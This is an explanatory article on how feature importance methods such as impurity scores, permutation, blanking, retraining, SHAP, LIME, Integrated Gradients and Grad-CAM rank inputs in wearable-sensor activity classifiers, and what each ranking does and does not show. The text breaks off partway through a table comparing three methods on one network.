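# Feature importance in activity classifiers and what it shows about what a model has learned

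## Activity classifiers and the question a feature ranking is asked to answer

Human activity recognition is the automatic labelling of what a person is doing from recorded data. The data usually come from motion sensors in a phone or on the body, sometimes from video, and the output is one label from a fixed list, such as walking, sitting or climbing stairs. Developers use these systems to watch over elderly people, follow patients in rehabilitation and track exercise, and some now build them into robots that share a workspace with people. A classifier, which is a statistical model fitted to examples with known labels, assigns the label. Most classifiers are too large for anyone to read directly, so researchers use feature importance methods, which score each input by how much it contributes to the model's predictions or accuracy and then rank the inputs by that score. A feature is any input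 that can receive a score. It may be a channel (one stream of sensor readings, such as the vertical axis of a chest accelerometer) or a number computed from a short stretch of signal.

### What the sensors measure

Wearable motion units combine up to three instruments, each with three axes at right angles. A gyroscope measures angular velocity, the rate at which the sensor's orientation changes. An accelerometer measures specific force, which includes both the sensor's acceleration and the earth's gravity (Kok, Hol and Schön, 2017, *Using Inertial Sensors for Position and Orientation Estimation*). A magnetometer measures the direction of the magnetic field, as a compass does.

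The gravity term matters a good deal for activity recognition. Inside an accelerometer a tiny mass hangs on springs, and the chip measures how far the mass has moved. Gravity pulling to the left and an acceleration of the casing to the right deflect the mass the same way, as Pedley (2013) explains in *Tilt Sensing Using a Three-Axis Accelerometer*, so the instrument cannot separate the two. With his sign convention the output is

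G = R(g − a)

where g is gravity, a is the linear acceleration of the device, and R is the rotation that converts directions in the room into directions along the device's own axes. When the device is still, a is zero and G is simply gravity as it falls on the three axes. Its total length is always 1 g, but its division among the axes depends on the tilt. A phone flat on a table gives (0, 0, 1). If someone raises one end by an angle θ, the reading becomes (−sin θ, 0, cos θ), so at 30 degrees the long axis shows −0.5 and the axis through the screen 0.87. A still accelerometer is therefore a tilt meter.

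Rotating the phone about the vertical does not change any component of G. The three components form a vector of fixed length, so they can determine only two angles. Pedley notes that the device needs a magnetometer to find the third, the heading relative to north. Tilt is often related to posture, but compass heading itself is not, since a person sits the same way whether the chair faces north or east.

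### From a recording to a label

Bragança, Colonna and colleagues (2022), in *How Validation Methodology Influences Human Activity Recognition Mobile Systems*, describe the usual procedure as data acquisition, preprocessing, segmentation into windows, feature extraction and classification, followed by evaluation. Three public datasets serve as examples:

- UCI HAR, which Anguita, Ghio and colleagues (2013) introduced in *A Public Domain Dataset for Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones*, has 30 volunteers, six activities and a phone at the waist that records acceleration and angular velocity 50 times a second.
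- WISDM, from Kwapisz, Weiss and Moore (2010), in *Activity Recognition using Cell Phone Accelerometers*, has 29 volunteers, six activities and a phone in the front trouser pocket that records acceleration 20 times a second.
- MHEALTH, according to the UC Irvine ML Repository's *MHEALTH* page, has ten volunteers, twelve activities and sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle that record acceleration, rate of turn and magnetic field 50 times a second.

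In UCI HAR, for example, the volunteers followed a fixed schedule of standing, sitting, lying, walking and climbing stairs, 12 or 15 seconds at a time, and went through it twice. The researchers then labelled the activities by hand from video, according to the UC Irvine ML Repository's *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* page. Schedules of this kind give clean labels, but *Recognizing Detailed Human Context In-the-Wild from Smartphones and Smartwatches* (2016) objects that people who follow a script produce simulated behaviour.

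Anguita and colleagues next filtered out noise and split the acceleration into gravity and body movement. Gravity hardly changes from moment to moment, so they treated everything slower than 0.3 cycles a second as gravity. They cut the signals into windows of 2.56 seconds, each overlapping the next by half. At 50 readings a second, a window holds 128 readings per channel, which suits the standard algorithm for frequency analysis. It is also long enough for a full walking cycle of two steps, even in a slow walker. Other studies use windows of one to ten seconds. Longer windows can hold more complex activities but delay the answer.

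The researchers computed 561 features from each window. Some are time-domain features, which are statistics of the readings such as the mean, the standard deviation or the correlation between two axes. Others are frequency-domain features, which describe how much of the signal oscillates at each rate. Walking produces a strong rhythm at the pace of the steps. In the WISDM recordings, readings on the vertical axis peak about every half second in walking and every quarter second in jogging. Kwapisz and colleagues used the interval between peaks as one of the 43 features they computed from each ten-second window. The UCI HAR features also include angles between vectors, some of which describe the phone's orientation relative to gravity.

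The features then go to a classifier. One common type is the tree ensemble. A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests to a window, such as whether the mean on one axis is below 0.5 g, until it reaches a label. An ensemble combines the outputs of many trees, either trained separately on random parts of the data or added one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on labelled windows. It can take the raw window and form its own internal features, in which case the inputs to score are channels and moments in time.

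The last step is to test the classifier on windows that were not used to train it. Anguita and colleagues set aside 30% of their data, 2,947 windows, for this test. Their classifier, a support vector machine (which finds the boundary with the widest margin between classes), labelled 96% of them correctly. The measured accuracy depends on how the test windows are chosen, because each person has a distinctive way of moving, which Bragança and colleagues call a personal signature, and a purely random split can put the same person's windows in both the training and test sets.

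### Three claims that a ranking can support

Suppose the mean reading on one axis comes first in a feature ranking. People draw at least three different conclusions from a result like that.

The most modest claim is association, meaning that the feature goes with the label in the recorded data. This describes the dataset and does not require a classifier. In *Significant Features for Human Activity Recognition Using Tri-Axial Accelerometers*, Bennasar, Price and colleagues (2022) ranked 193 features this way on four public datasets, using mutual information, the amount by which knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. Their method picks the most informative feature first. It then pairs each remaining feature with every feature already chosen, computes how much each pair jointly reveals about the label, and takes the lowest value as that feature's score. The feature with the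 highest score is added next, which favours features that add new information. On WISDM, the root mean square of the signal ranked first, and the plain mean was near the top. The researchers had filtered gravity out of the signal for most features but computed the mean from the unfiltered readings, so the mean still reflected the tilt of the phone.

Even at this level, the meaning of a top-ranked feature depends on where the phone was worn. Bennasar and colleagues list the WISDM phone as worn at the waist, but Kwapisz and colleagues, who collected the data, had it in the trouser pocket. The mean on one axis describes the angle of the trunk if the phone is at the waist and the angle of the thigh if it is in the pocket.

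A stronger conclusion is that the model depends on the feature, meaning that this particular model's output changes when the feature changes. A feature can be associated with the label without the model depending on it, because many of the 561 features carry nearly the same information, and a model may use one and ignore another that is equally associated with the label. The reverse also happens when a model fits noise and so depends on a feature that has no stable relation to any activity. Testing dependence requires access to the trained model, and scoring methods (counting a feature's use in tree splits, shuffling its values, dividing up a prediction among the inputs) define "depends" in slightly different ways.

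Most readers want to conclude that the model has learned to recognise the activity itself. Its designers hope that the classifier responds to a particular property of the activity, the intended concept, but training reinforces any pattern that predicts the label. Some of these patterns are cues, which occur with the label in the recorded data but are not part of the activity. A model that relies on a cue can do as well on the test as one that relies on the concept, as long as the test data contain the same cue.

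The lying and standing classes in UCI HAR show how much these conclusions can differ. With the phone at the waist, gravity falls along one axis when the wearer stands and along another when the wearer lies down, so the association between tilt and posture is hardly in doubt. The classifier of Anguita and colleagues labelled all 537 lying windows correctly and gave no other window that label. Its errors also fit a reliance on tilt. It labelled 57 of 491 sitting windows as standing and 14 of 532 standing windows as sitting, which the researchers attributed to the location of the device. A belt stays at much the same angle in both postures, but a thigh changes angle, and Kwapisz and colleagues report that for a phone in the trouser pocket, orientation against gravity is the main difference between sitting and standing.

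An error pattern is only indirect evidence of dependence. A direct test would rotate the gravity readings in the standing windows by 90 degrees, leave the other signals alone, and count how many labels change to lying. If nearly all of them do, association and dependence both hold, but the model may have learned to respond to a person lying down or only to a phone on its side. In the UCI HAR recordings the two almost always occur together. One can occur without the other when someone bends down to tie a shoe, dozes in a reclining chair, or takes the phone off the belt and puts it on a table, but the six scheduled activities include none of these. MHEALTH would allow a partial check, because one of its exercises is bending forward at the waist, which tips the chest sensor while the wearer stays on their feet.

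Tilt is also hard to classify as either concept or cue. If "lying" means that the trunk is horizontal, the tilt of a firmly attached sensor measures almost exactly that, but if a hospital wants the label to mean "resting in bed", tilt only accompanies it. Importance scores can't be used to settle this, because the answer depends on what the designers want the label to mean and how the sensor will be worn in use.

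### What people use rankings for

Current practice makes these claims easy to confuse. In their April 2026 review, *Explainable Human Activity Recognition*, Kundu, Chen and colleagues find that most work explains a model after training, and that scores for channels, time windows or frequency bands remain the most common kind of explanation. Researchers often judge these explanations just by looking at them. The review finds no standard protocol for evaluating them, and it describes gradient-based methods as "correlation-based, not causal". How much these limitations matter depends on what the ranking is used for.

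Choosing sensors requires the least evidence from a feature ranking. A team that wants to drop half its features needs to know only that the remaining ones are associated with the label and that the classifier still works with them. Bennasar and colleagues tested this on WISDM, where a support vector machine reached 74% accuracy with the top feature alone, 88% with the top 30 and 93% with all 193. The reason the features predict the label matters only if the product will run under different conditions from the recording, because the chosen sensors may measure a cue that will be missing there instead of the activity itself.

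For debugging, a feature score should show a developer what the model depends on, whether or not it should. Kundu and colleagues describe a study that classified seven activities with a mean accuracy of about 98.7%, in which the explanations gave consistent weight to orientation angles and time, and less to acceleration. Time is not obviously part of any activity. If "time" means a window's position in the recording, the classifier may have learned the order of activities in the session, which a developer who knows that order could quickly check.

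A scientific claim needs at least good evidence that the feature measures the movement and not something that happened alongside it. This requirement is easy to miss because researchers often use the same ranking both to simplify a model and to interpret it. In one study that the review covers, researchers shuffled the signals from muscle electrodes and motion sensors and measured how much performance fell. Kundu and colleagues say that the result supports both a simpler model and a "clinically meaningful interpretation". Simplifying the model requires only knowing how much it depends on each signal. The clinical interpretation also requires that the muscle signals reflect how the muscles work in that activity, and not, for instance, how the electrodes sat on particular volunteers. The review also repeats, without a caveat, an agricultural study's conclusion that torso magnetometers were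 dominant in capturing core movements, although a torso magnetometer responds to the direction a worker faces as well as to bending.

Explaining a decision to a user requires showing which inputs in a particular window led the model to produce that label. The explanation needs faithfulness, which means that it matches what the model computes. Users and clinicians can usually judge only its plausibility, or whether it looks reasonable to them. A faithful score can support a message such as "lying, because the sensor at your waist is horizontal". The message "lying, because you are resting" also implies that the model recognizes resting, but a phone left on its side on a table could trigger the same message.

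## Scores from tree splits, shuffling and removal

A feature score can explain one decision or describe the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, which Kundu and colleagues call a global explanation. Researchers can obtain a global score by adding up how well a feature separated the labels as decision trees were grown, shuffling its values in a trained model, replacing the values with a constant, or deleting the feature and retraining. These methods often rank features differently because each measures something different.

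### Impurity importance

Impurity importance applies only to trees. It is built into random forests, which are ensembles of trees trained on random parts of the data. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) count this measure among the milestones of their field.

A tree grows by splitting its training windows into smaller and smaller groups, called nodes. At each node the training algorithm looks for the threshold test that separates the labels best, which usually means the largest fall in Gini impurity. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the labels in a node, then

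Gini impurity = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + …

The result is zero when all windows in the node have the same label, and 0.5 when two labels are equally common.

A set of eight training windows, four of walking and four of sitting, has an impurity of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If a threshold on one feature puts three walking windows and one sitting window on one side, and one walking window and three sitting windows on the other, each side has an impurity of 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. The average of the two sides, weighted by their number of windows, is also 0.375, so the split reduces impurity by 0.125. A split that separated the two activities completely would reduce it by 0.5.

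To score a feature, the software adds up these reductions over every node that splits on it and divides by the number of trees, as Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) explain in *The revival of the Gini importance?* Most programs also give more weight to nodes that contain more windows. The score needs no test data and almost no extra computation, since the algorithm calculates every reduction during training. It shows how much the splits on a feature helped sort the training windows.

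This score is biased towards features with many possible thresholds, because the algorithm tries every threshold on each candidate feature and keeps the best result. A feature with only two values allows one threshold, but a mean acceleration that differs in all eight windows allows seven, which gives it more chances to score well by luck. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) compares this to running many statistical tests at once.

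With eight windows, the effect of chance can be calculated exactly. Four walking and four sitting labels can be arranged in 70 ways, all equally likely if a feature has nothing to do with the activity. A two-valued feature with four windows on each side reduces impurity by at least 0.125 in 34 of the 70 arrangements, or 49%. A feature with eight different values does so in 54, or 77%.

Strobl and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with 120 cases and two possible outcomes. They used one continuous feature and four categorical features with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories, none of them related to the outcome. Across 1,000 runs, impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and the features with many categories. The researchers then made the two-category feature informative, so that one outcome had a probability of 30% in one category and 70% in the other. Impurity importance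 still failed to identify it.

In activity recognition, the bias matters when a ranking includes both features with many distinct values and features with few. The mean of a channel differs in almost every window, while the number of peaks takes only a few values and a marker for left or right pocket takes two. A time stamp differs in every window, so it has as many possible split thresholds as any feature can have.

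Split-based scores can also mislead because they are computed from the training data. A tree that keeps splitting until its nodes are pure will eventually split on noise, and each of those splits raises some feature's score. *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, from the documentation of the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, shows this with a column of random numbers and a column of random categories. Both columns score above zero, and the random numbers score much higher.

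Nembrini and colleagues correct for the thresholds by adding a shuffled copy of each feature. The copy has the same possible thresholds but no information about the label, so any reduction in impurity it produces is due to chance. They subtract this reduction from the feature's score. The correction adds little computing time. On a leukemia dataset with 7,129 features, growing the forest and computing the scores took 3.7 seconds with ordinary impurity importance, 3.9 with the correction and 46.8 with permutation importance.

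### Permutation importance

Permutation importance works with any trained classifier and a set of labelled windows, preferably ones that the model has not seen in training. A researcher first measures the model's accuracy, then shuffles one feature's values among the windows and runs the same model again. Every other feature stays in place. One shuffle may do unusually little or unusually much damage, so the researcher repeats the step K times and takes the average. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* gives the formula as

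importance of feature j = s − (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

where s is the accuracy on the intact data and s₁ to s_K are the accuracies after each shuffle of feature j.

The following example uses invented numbers. A simple classifier labels a window "standing" if the mean acceleration on the vertical axis is above 0.5 g, and "lying" otherwise.

| True label | Vertical mean | Vertical mean after one shuffle | Label after the shuffle |
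|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 1.0 g | 0.1 g | Lying (wrong) |
| Standing | 0.9 g | 0.9 g | Standing |
| Lying | 0.1 g | 1.0 g | Standing (wrong) |
| Lying | 0.0 g | 0.0 g | Lying |

Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. A different shuffle might only swap the values of the two standing windows and leave accuracy at 100%, or give every window a value from the other activity and reduce accuracy to zero. Accuracy averages 50% over all 24 possible orders, so the importance of the vertical mean is 0.5.

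Every other feature has an importance of exactly zero, because the classifier does not use it. Even a feature that perfectly separates standing from lying would score zero if the classifier did not use it, so permutation importance can miss an association in the data.

The opposite can happen too. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two independent on/off features, where the label is 1 only if exactly one of them is on. Neither feature alone gives any information about the label, but a perfect model needs both, and shuffling either one reduces its accuracy to 50%. A ranking based on each feature's own association with the label would put both at zero.

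Testing on new windows removes the main weakness of impurity importance, since a pattern the model has memorised does not raise accuracy there. Chance still affects the scores. In simulations by Strobl and colleagues, uninformative features had an average permutation importance close to zero, but the scores varied more from run to run for features with many categories. A standard random forest ranked the informative feature first in 93% of runs when its effect was strong, but in only 19% when its effect was weak (probabilities of 45% and 55%). The researchers recommend repeating the analysis with different random seeds before interpreting a ranking.

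With activity data, the researcher must also decide what to shuffle. For a neural network that takes raw signals, it makes sense to shuffle a whole channel across windows, so that each window receives the complete sequence of readings from another. This preserves the rhythm of the movement but puts it in the wrong window. Shuffling individual readings within a window would also destroy the rhythm, so it tests something different. To score a whole sensor, the researcher has to shuffle all its channels together. Any shuffle also separates a feature from others that normally vary with it, which can distort the score.

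### Blanking a feature

Blanking sets a feature to the same value, c, in every test window and leaves the model as it is:

importance of feature j = s − (accuracy with feature j set to c)

Ablation with a fixed value takes one run per feature, because it has no randomness to average out. *FORTE* (2026), which describes a system for scoring features at Pinterest, also distinguishes its ablation test, which fills in fixed values, from its permutation test, which uses values that occur in the data.

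The score depends on the choice of c, even when the model and the test data stay the same. Suppose the simple classifier above correctly labels a test set of 90 standing windows and 10 lying windows. If a researcher sets the vertical mean to 0 g in every window, the classifier labels them all as lying, accuracy falls to 10% and the feature's importance is 0.9. If the researcher uses 1 g instead, the classifier labels them all as standing, accuracy falls only to 90% and the importance is 0.1.

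In raw accelerometer data, zero on all three axes means that the device is in free fall, so zero is not a neutral replacement value. In Pedley's formula, G = R(g − a), the output is zero only if a equals g. People produce such readings for a fraction of a second when they jump or fall. If a developer writes zeros into all three channels for a 2.56-second window, the model receives the signal of a phone that has dropped about 32 metres. The loss of accuracy therefore partly reflects how the model happens to respond to an input unlike anything in its training data.

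The effect of zeroing even a single axis depends on posture. In a standing window, zeroing the vertical axis removes nearly the whole 1 g, which again resembles free fall. In a lying window, that axis already reads close to zero, so zeroing it changes almost nothing.

Many developers standardise features before training, which means subtracting the average of the training data and dividing by the standard deviation:

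z = (x − average) / standard deviation

When a feature is standardised, a value of zero is the average reading. Borella, Cakmakci and colleagues, in *Effective Sensor Selection for Human Activity Recognition via Shapley Value*, standardised their features and filled any gaps with the average, so a missing reading entered their model as zero. A model trained on such data has at least had that value among its training inputs.

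Filling a blanked axis with its training average can still produce unrealistic data. If half the training windows show someone standing, with 1 g on the vertical axis, and half show someone lying down, with 0 g, the average is 0.5 g. The other two axes read close to zero in a standing window, so blanking the vertical axis leaves a total of only about 0.5 g, which a phone at rest cannot produce. A blanking result is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers report the fill value and whether they applied it before or after standardisation. To learn what happens when a sensor fails in use, they should fill in whatever the failed sensor would send.

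### Dropping a feature and retraining

Shuffling and blanking test a model that has already learned to use the feature. A model trained without the feature might have found the same information elsewhere. To test this, researchers delete the feature from the training and test data, train a new model with the same algorithm, and compare the two accuracies:

importance of feature j = s − (accuracy of a new model trained without feature j)

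Statisticians call this method leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO.

*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated example in which shuffling features and removing them produce different scores. The value to predict is 2x₁ + x₃ plus a little noise. Another feature, x₂, has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. In a random forest, shuffling gave x₁ a score 3.7 times that of x₃, while dropping each feature and retraining gave it a score only 1.5 times that of x₃.

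This is because x₂ can partly replace x₁. With a perfect model and features with a variance of 1, shuffling x₁ replaces 2x₁ with an unrelated quantity of the same spread, which adds 4 + 4 = 8 to the average squared error. A model trained without x₁ can use x₂ to predict 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in x₁, so the error rises by only 4 × 0.36 = 1.44. For x₃, which has no substitute, shuffling adds 2 and removal adds 1. The ideal ratios of x₁'s score to x₃'s are therefore 4 for shuffling and 1.44 for removal, close to those in the simulation.

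A low score after retraining means that the remaining features can replace the removed one, even if the original model relied on it heavily. In UCI HAR, dropping one of the features that describe tilt would probably reduce accuracy only slightly, because a new model could get the tilt from the others.

A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on compass heading can shuffle the magnetometer channels to see whether the current model uses them. Retraining without the magnetometer shows whether a new model could manage without it, but gives little information about a model already running on people's watches. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) notes more generally that permutation results apply to one specific model, while retraining results can be extended to the learning algorithm.

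The two methods also disagree on real data. Ewald and colleagues applied both to a random forest that predicted daily bike rentals. Both rankings placed temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since recording began in the top six features, but in different orders. Neither order is correct in general, and *Feature Importance* (2023), a review of the statistical definitions, states that "there is no ground truth for variable importance".

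Retraining is by far the most expensive of the four methods, as the 561 features of UCI HAR illustrate:

| Score | What it requires | Extra work for 561 features | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | A tree ensemble and its training record | Almost none | How well splits on the feature sorted the training windows |
| Permutation importance | Any trained model and labelled test windows | 5,610 runs over the test set, with ten shuffles per feature | How much this model's accuracy depends on the feature |
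| Blanking | The same, and a value to fill in | 561 runs over the test set | How this model performs with the feature fixed at that value |
| Drop and retrain | The training algorithm, training data and test data | 561 new models | Whether the other features can replace this one |

If a neural network takes an hour to train, training 561 new models takes more than three weeks. Burk and colleagues also recommend training several models per feature when the algorithm involves randomness. Researchers can keep the training time manageable by removing features in groups. Testing each of the three sensor positions in MHEALTH, for instance, requires only three new models.

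### A sensor ranking checked by removal

Borella and colleagues used removal to check a ranking of sensors. Their data came from HuGaDB, in which 18 people wore motion sensors on both thighs, shins and feet, and electrodes on both thighs to record muscle activity. These eight sensors supplied 38 channels. A tree ensemble classified each set of simultaneous readings as one of ten activities, without grouping the readings into windows.

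The researchers ranked the units with SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features, and gave each unit the score of its highest-ranked channel. The two shins came first, followed by the thighs, the feet and the electrodes. They then compared the accuracy of three sets of units:

| Units | Channels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 38 | 84.7% |
| Top three (both shins, left thigh) | 18 | 81.7% |
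| Bottom three (right foot, both electrodes) | 8 | 63.5% |

Removing five of the eight units reduced performance by only three percentage points, which is good evidence that the top three are enough for most of these activities. The poor result for the bottom three is weaker evidence for the ranking. Each electrode has one channel and each motion unit has six, so the top three supplied more than twice as many channels as the bottom three. Comparing the two shins with the two feet would have been fairer. The top-ranked units also did better than randomly chosen ones, especially when the researchers used only one or two, but a random choice can also include electrodes, which have fewer channels.

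Overall accuracy hides large differences between activities. With the top three units, the classifier recognised sitting almost as well as with all eight, but the share of "going down" readings it labelled correctly fell from 89% to 78%. Even with all eight units, it recognised only 33% of readings from riding up in an elevator. This is not surprising, since a person in an elevator is mostly standing still and the sensors were all on the legs.

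Borella and colleagues used 80% of the data for training, 10% for computing the SHAP values and 10% for testing, but do not say whether they kept each person's readings in the same set. If they did not, the accuracies may be higher than the model would achieve for a new wearer. Their comparison also implies that they trained a new model for each set of units, though they do not say so explicitly. If they did, the small loss in accuracy shows that the top three units can largely replace the other five, but not how much the original model used those five.

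The result also does not show that all three of the top units are necessary. Two of them are the shin units, and in walking and running each leg makes much the same movement in turn, so one shin unit might do nearly as well as two. Borella and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for correlations between sensors. Retraining without one shin unit, then without the other, would directly test whether one is enough.

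## Scores that divide up a prediction, and why methods disagree

Shuffling, blanking and retraining measure how accuracy changes over a whole test set. Another group of methods divides the model's output for a single window among its inputs. The output is usually the probability of the predicted activity, or the raw score from which a network computes that probability. Researchers can average the results over many windows to get a global ranking.

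### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For a classifier, the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. A feature's score is the average change in output when it is added to those already included, taken over every order in which the features could be added.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's output for "lying" is 0.10 with no information about the window, 0.50 with only the tilt of the chest, 0.20 with only the intensity of movement, and 0.90 with both. Tilt adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. Movement adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.80, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

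For n features, the formula is

φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where S runs through every set of features that leaves out feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the output when the model has only those features. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP framework on this idea. They defined a class of methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores, and proved that only one solution in the class satisfies three desirable properties. The scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output, and an absent feature must score zero. The third property, consistency, means that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature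 contributes more.

A trained classifier can't run with an input missing, so the software has to fill in values for absent features, as in blanking. Tempel, Ihlen and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Human Activity Recognition with SHAP*, used 100 randomly chosen training examples as their baseline. Each score then describes how one window differs from that baseline. A horizontal chest stands out against a baseline of people walking, but hardly at all against a baseline of people in bed.

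Exact calculation quickly becomes impossible, because each added feature doubles the number of sets. Eight sensors give 256 sets and 23 channels give about 8.4 million. The usual alternative is to sample:

1. Fill every feature with its baseline value and run the model.
2. Put the features in a random order.
3. Replace the baseline values with the window's own values, one feature at a time. Run the model after each replacement and credit the change in output to that feature.
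4. Repeat with new random orders and average the credits.

With eight sensors and 20 orders, this takes 160 runs per window plus the starting run. The estimate is rough because each sensor comes last in only two or three of the 20 orders.

For tree ensembles, a method called TreeSHAP computes the scores without sampling. Each path through a tree tests only a few features, and the others cannot affect the output at the end of that path. The algorithm therefore tracks what proportion of feature sets would lead down each branch. When a test involves an absent feature, a common version follows both branches and weights them by how many training windows took each. Each feature's score for the ensemble is the sum of its scores for the individual trees.

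### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It approximates a complex model with a simple one that only has to be right near a single window. The researcher first divides the window into parts, such as half-second segments of each channel. The software makes many copies with random parts masked or altered, runs the classifier on all of them, and fits a linear model to the outputs. Copies that resemble the original window count for more. Kundu and colleagues write this as choosing the simple model g that minimises

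L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g reproduces the classifier f, πₓ gives more weight to copies close to the window x, and Ω is a penalty for using many features. The coefficients of g are the scores.

Unlike Shapley values, LIME scores do not have to add up to the prediction, and they depend on how the researcher divides the window, masks the parts and defines closeness. Kernel SHAP, another approximation, uses the same kind of regression, but with weights that make the coefficients Shapley values.

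The study that gave consistent weight to orientation angles and time used LIME. According to Kundu and colleagues, the researchers warned that correlated features and their own noise-handling steps could make the explanations vary from window to window. The review also describes a study of brain signals in which LIME gave individual features weights of up to 36% in one window labelled "working", but the researchers found that strong correlations between channels affected the stability of the results.

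Altered copies can also show movements that no person could make. *Choose Your Explanation* (Tempel, Groos and colleagues, 2024) points out that random changes to a skeleton's joint positions easily produce such movements, and that this makes the explanation unreliable.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients applies to neural networks and other models with a gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. A gradient measured only at the window being classified can be misleading. For example, a network's output for "lying" might rise steadily from 0 to 1 as the trunk tilts from upright to 45 degrees, and then stay at 1. If the wearer is lying flat, at 90 degrees, a slight change in tilt doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero even though the tilt produced the label.

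Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by measuring the gradient all the way from a baseline to the window. For input i, the score is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x

where x is the window and x′ is the baseline. In the tilt example, the gradient is 1/45 per degree over the first half of the line and zero over the second half, so it averages 1/90. Multiplied by 90 degrees, this gives tilt a score of 1, which is the full change in output.

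The scores for all inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′). In practice, the software averages the gradient at a limited number of points. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) cites a finding that 20 to 300 steps bring the result within 5%, and describes the choice of baseline as an open research question.

The argument for the method is based on axioms, which are rules that any good score should obey. If the window and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Two networks whose outputs match for every input must get the same scores. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats the original claim that no other method satisfies a certain set of axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work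 found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It then proves uniqueness within a class of methods, using different sets of axioms.

Even for a very simple model, good axioms don't lead every method to the same answer. Suppose the output is a² × b, both features equal 1 in the window, and both equal 0 in the baseline:

| Method | Score for a | Score for b |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when the feature is blanked | 1 | 1 |
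| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Gradient at the window itself | 2 | 1 |

Blanking either feature reduces the output to zero. In the Shapley calculation, whichever feature is added second gets all the credit, so averaging over the two orders splits it equally. Integrated Gradients follows a line along which the output is always twice as sensitive to a as to b. All four rows are correct because each measures a different property of the same model.

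### Grad-CAM

Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, or Grad-CAM, scores positions inside a network instead of its raw inputs. It needs a network with convolutional layers, which slide small pattern detectors along the signal or over a skeleton. Each detector produces a feature map that records how strongly it responds at each position. The researcher chooses a layer and an activity, and the software computes

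αₖ = average over all positions of ∂y/∂Aₖ

heatmap = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

where y is the network's score for the activity and Aₖ is the k-th feature map.

For example, suppose a layer has two maps over three stretches of time, (0, 2, 1) and (3, 0, 0), with weights of 0.5 and −1. The weighted sum is (−3, 1, 0.5), and replacing the negative value with zero gives (0, 1, 0.5). The heatmap highlights the middle stretch. If earlier layers have mixed the signals from the accelerometer and the gyroscope, the heatmap doesn't show whether the accelerometer or the gyroscope mattered there.

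Grad-CAM needs no baseline, but its result depends on the layer used. Tempel, Groos and colleagues computed Grad-CAM at several layers of two skeleton networks. They compared values from the early branches, which process position, velocity, bone and acceleration data, with those from a late layer. The rank correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.16, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Even between two late layers, the correlation was only 0.24 in one network and −0.13 in the other.

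### From single windows to a global ranking

To rank whole sensors, researchers usually take the absolute value of every score and average over windows, moments and channels:

importance of sensor g = average of |score| over N windows, T moments and the channels of g

Averaging a sensor's scores over all windows is convenient, but it can hide a sensor that matters for only one activity. Suppose an ankle sensor scores 0.6 in jogging windows and zero in eleven other equally common activities, for an average of 0.05. A wrist sensor that scores 0.1 in every window averages twice as much and ranks higher, even if the model cannot recognise jogging without the ankle sensor. Ranking the sensors separately for each activity would show that the ankle sensor matters for jogging.

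Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling, but the scores then no longer add up to the prediction. A channel that adds 0.2 at one moment and subtracts 0.2 at the next contributes nothing in total, yet its average absolute score is 0.2. So a sensor with 40% of the absolute attribution may not account for 40% of the prediction.

Averaging over channels lowers a sensor's score when only one of its three axes is useful. The best-channel rule that Borella and colleagues used avoids this but leaves out everything the other channels add.

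### One classifier under three methods

In *Multi-Method Explainability for Multi-Sensor Wearable HAR*, Kurniawan, Caesarendra and colleagues (2025) applied blanking, Integrated Gradients and Shapley sampling to the same network. Their preprint appeared in December 2025, and a revised version followed in January 2026. Neither version has been peer reviewed.

The network classifies ten-second windows from MHEALTH into twelve activities. It has an LSTM layer, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward. Eight volunteers supplied the training data and the other two supplied 1,351 test windows, of which the network labelled 98.2% correctly. The researchers grouped the 23 channels into eight sensors. The tables in both versions give the same results for blanking and Integrated Gradients, and both texts describe the same Shapley ranking:

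| Sensor | Accuracy after blanking | Share of Integrated Gradients | Shapley ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle magnetometer | 0.511 | 1.4% | Bottom three |
| Wrist accelerometer | 0.824 | 48.6% | First |
| Ankle accelerometer | 0.830 | 18.2% | Second |
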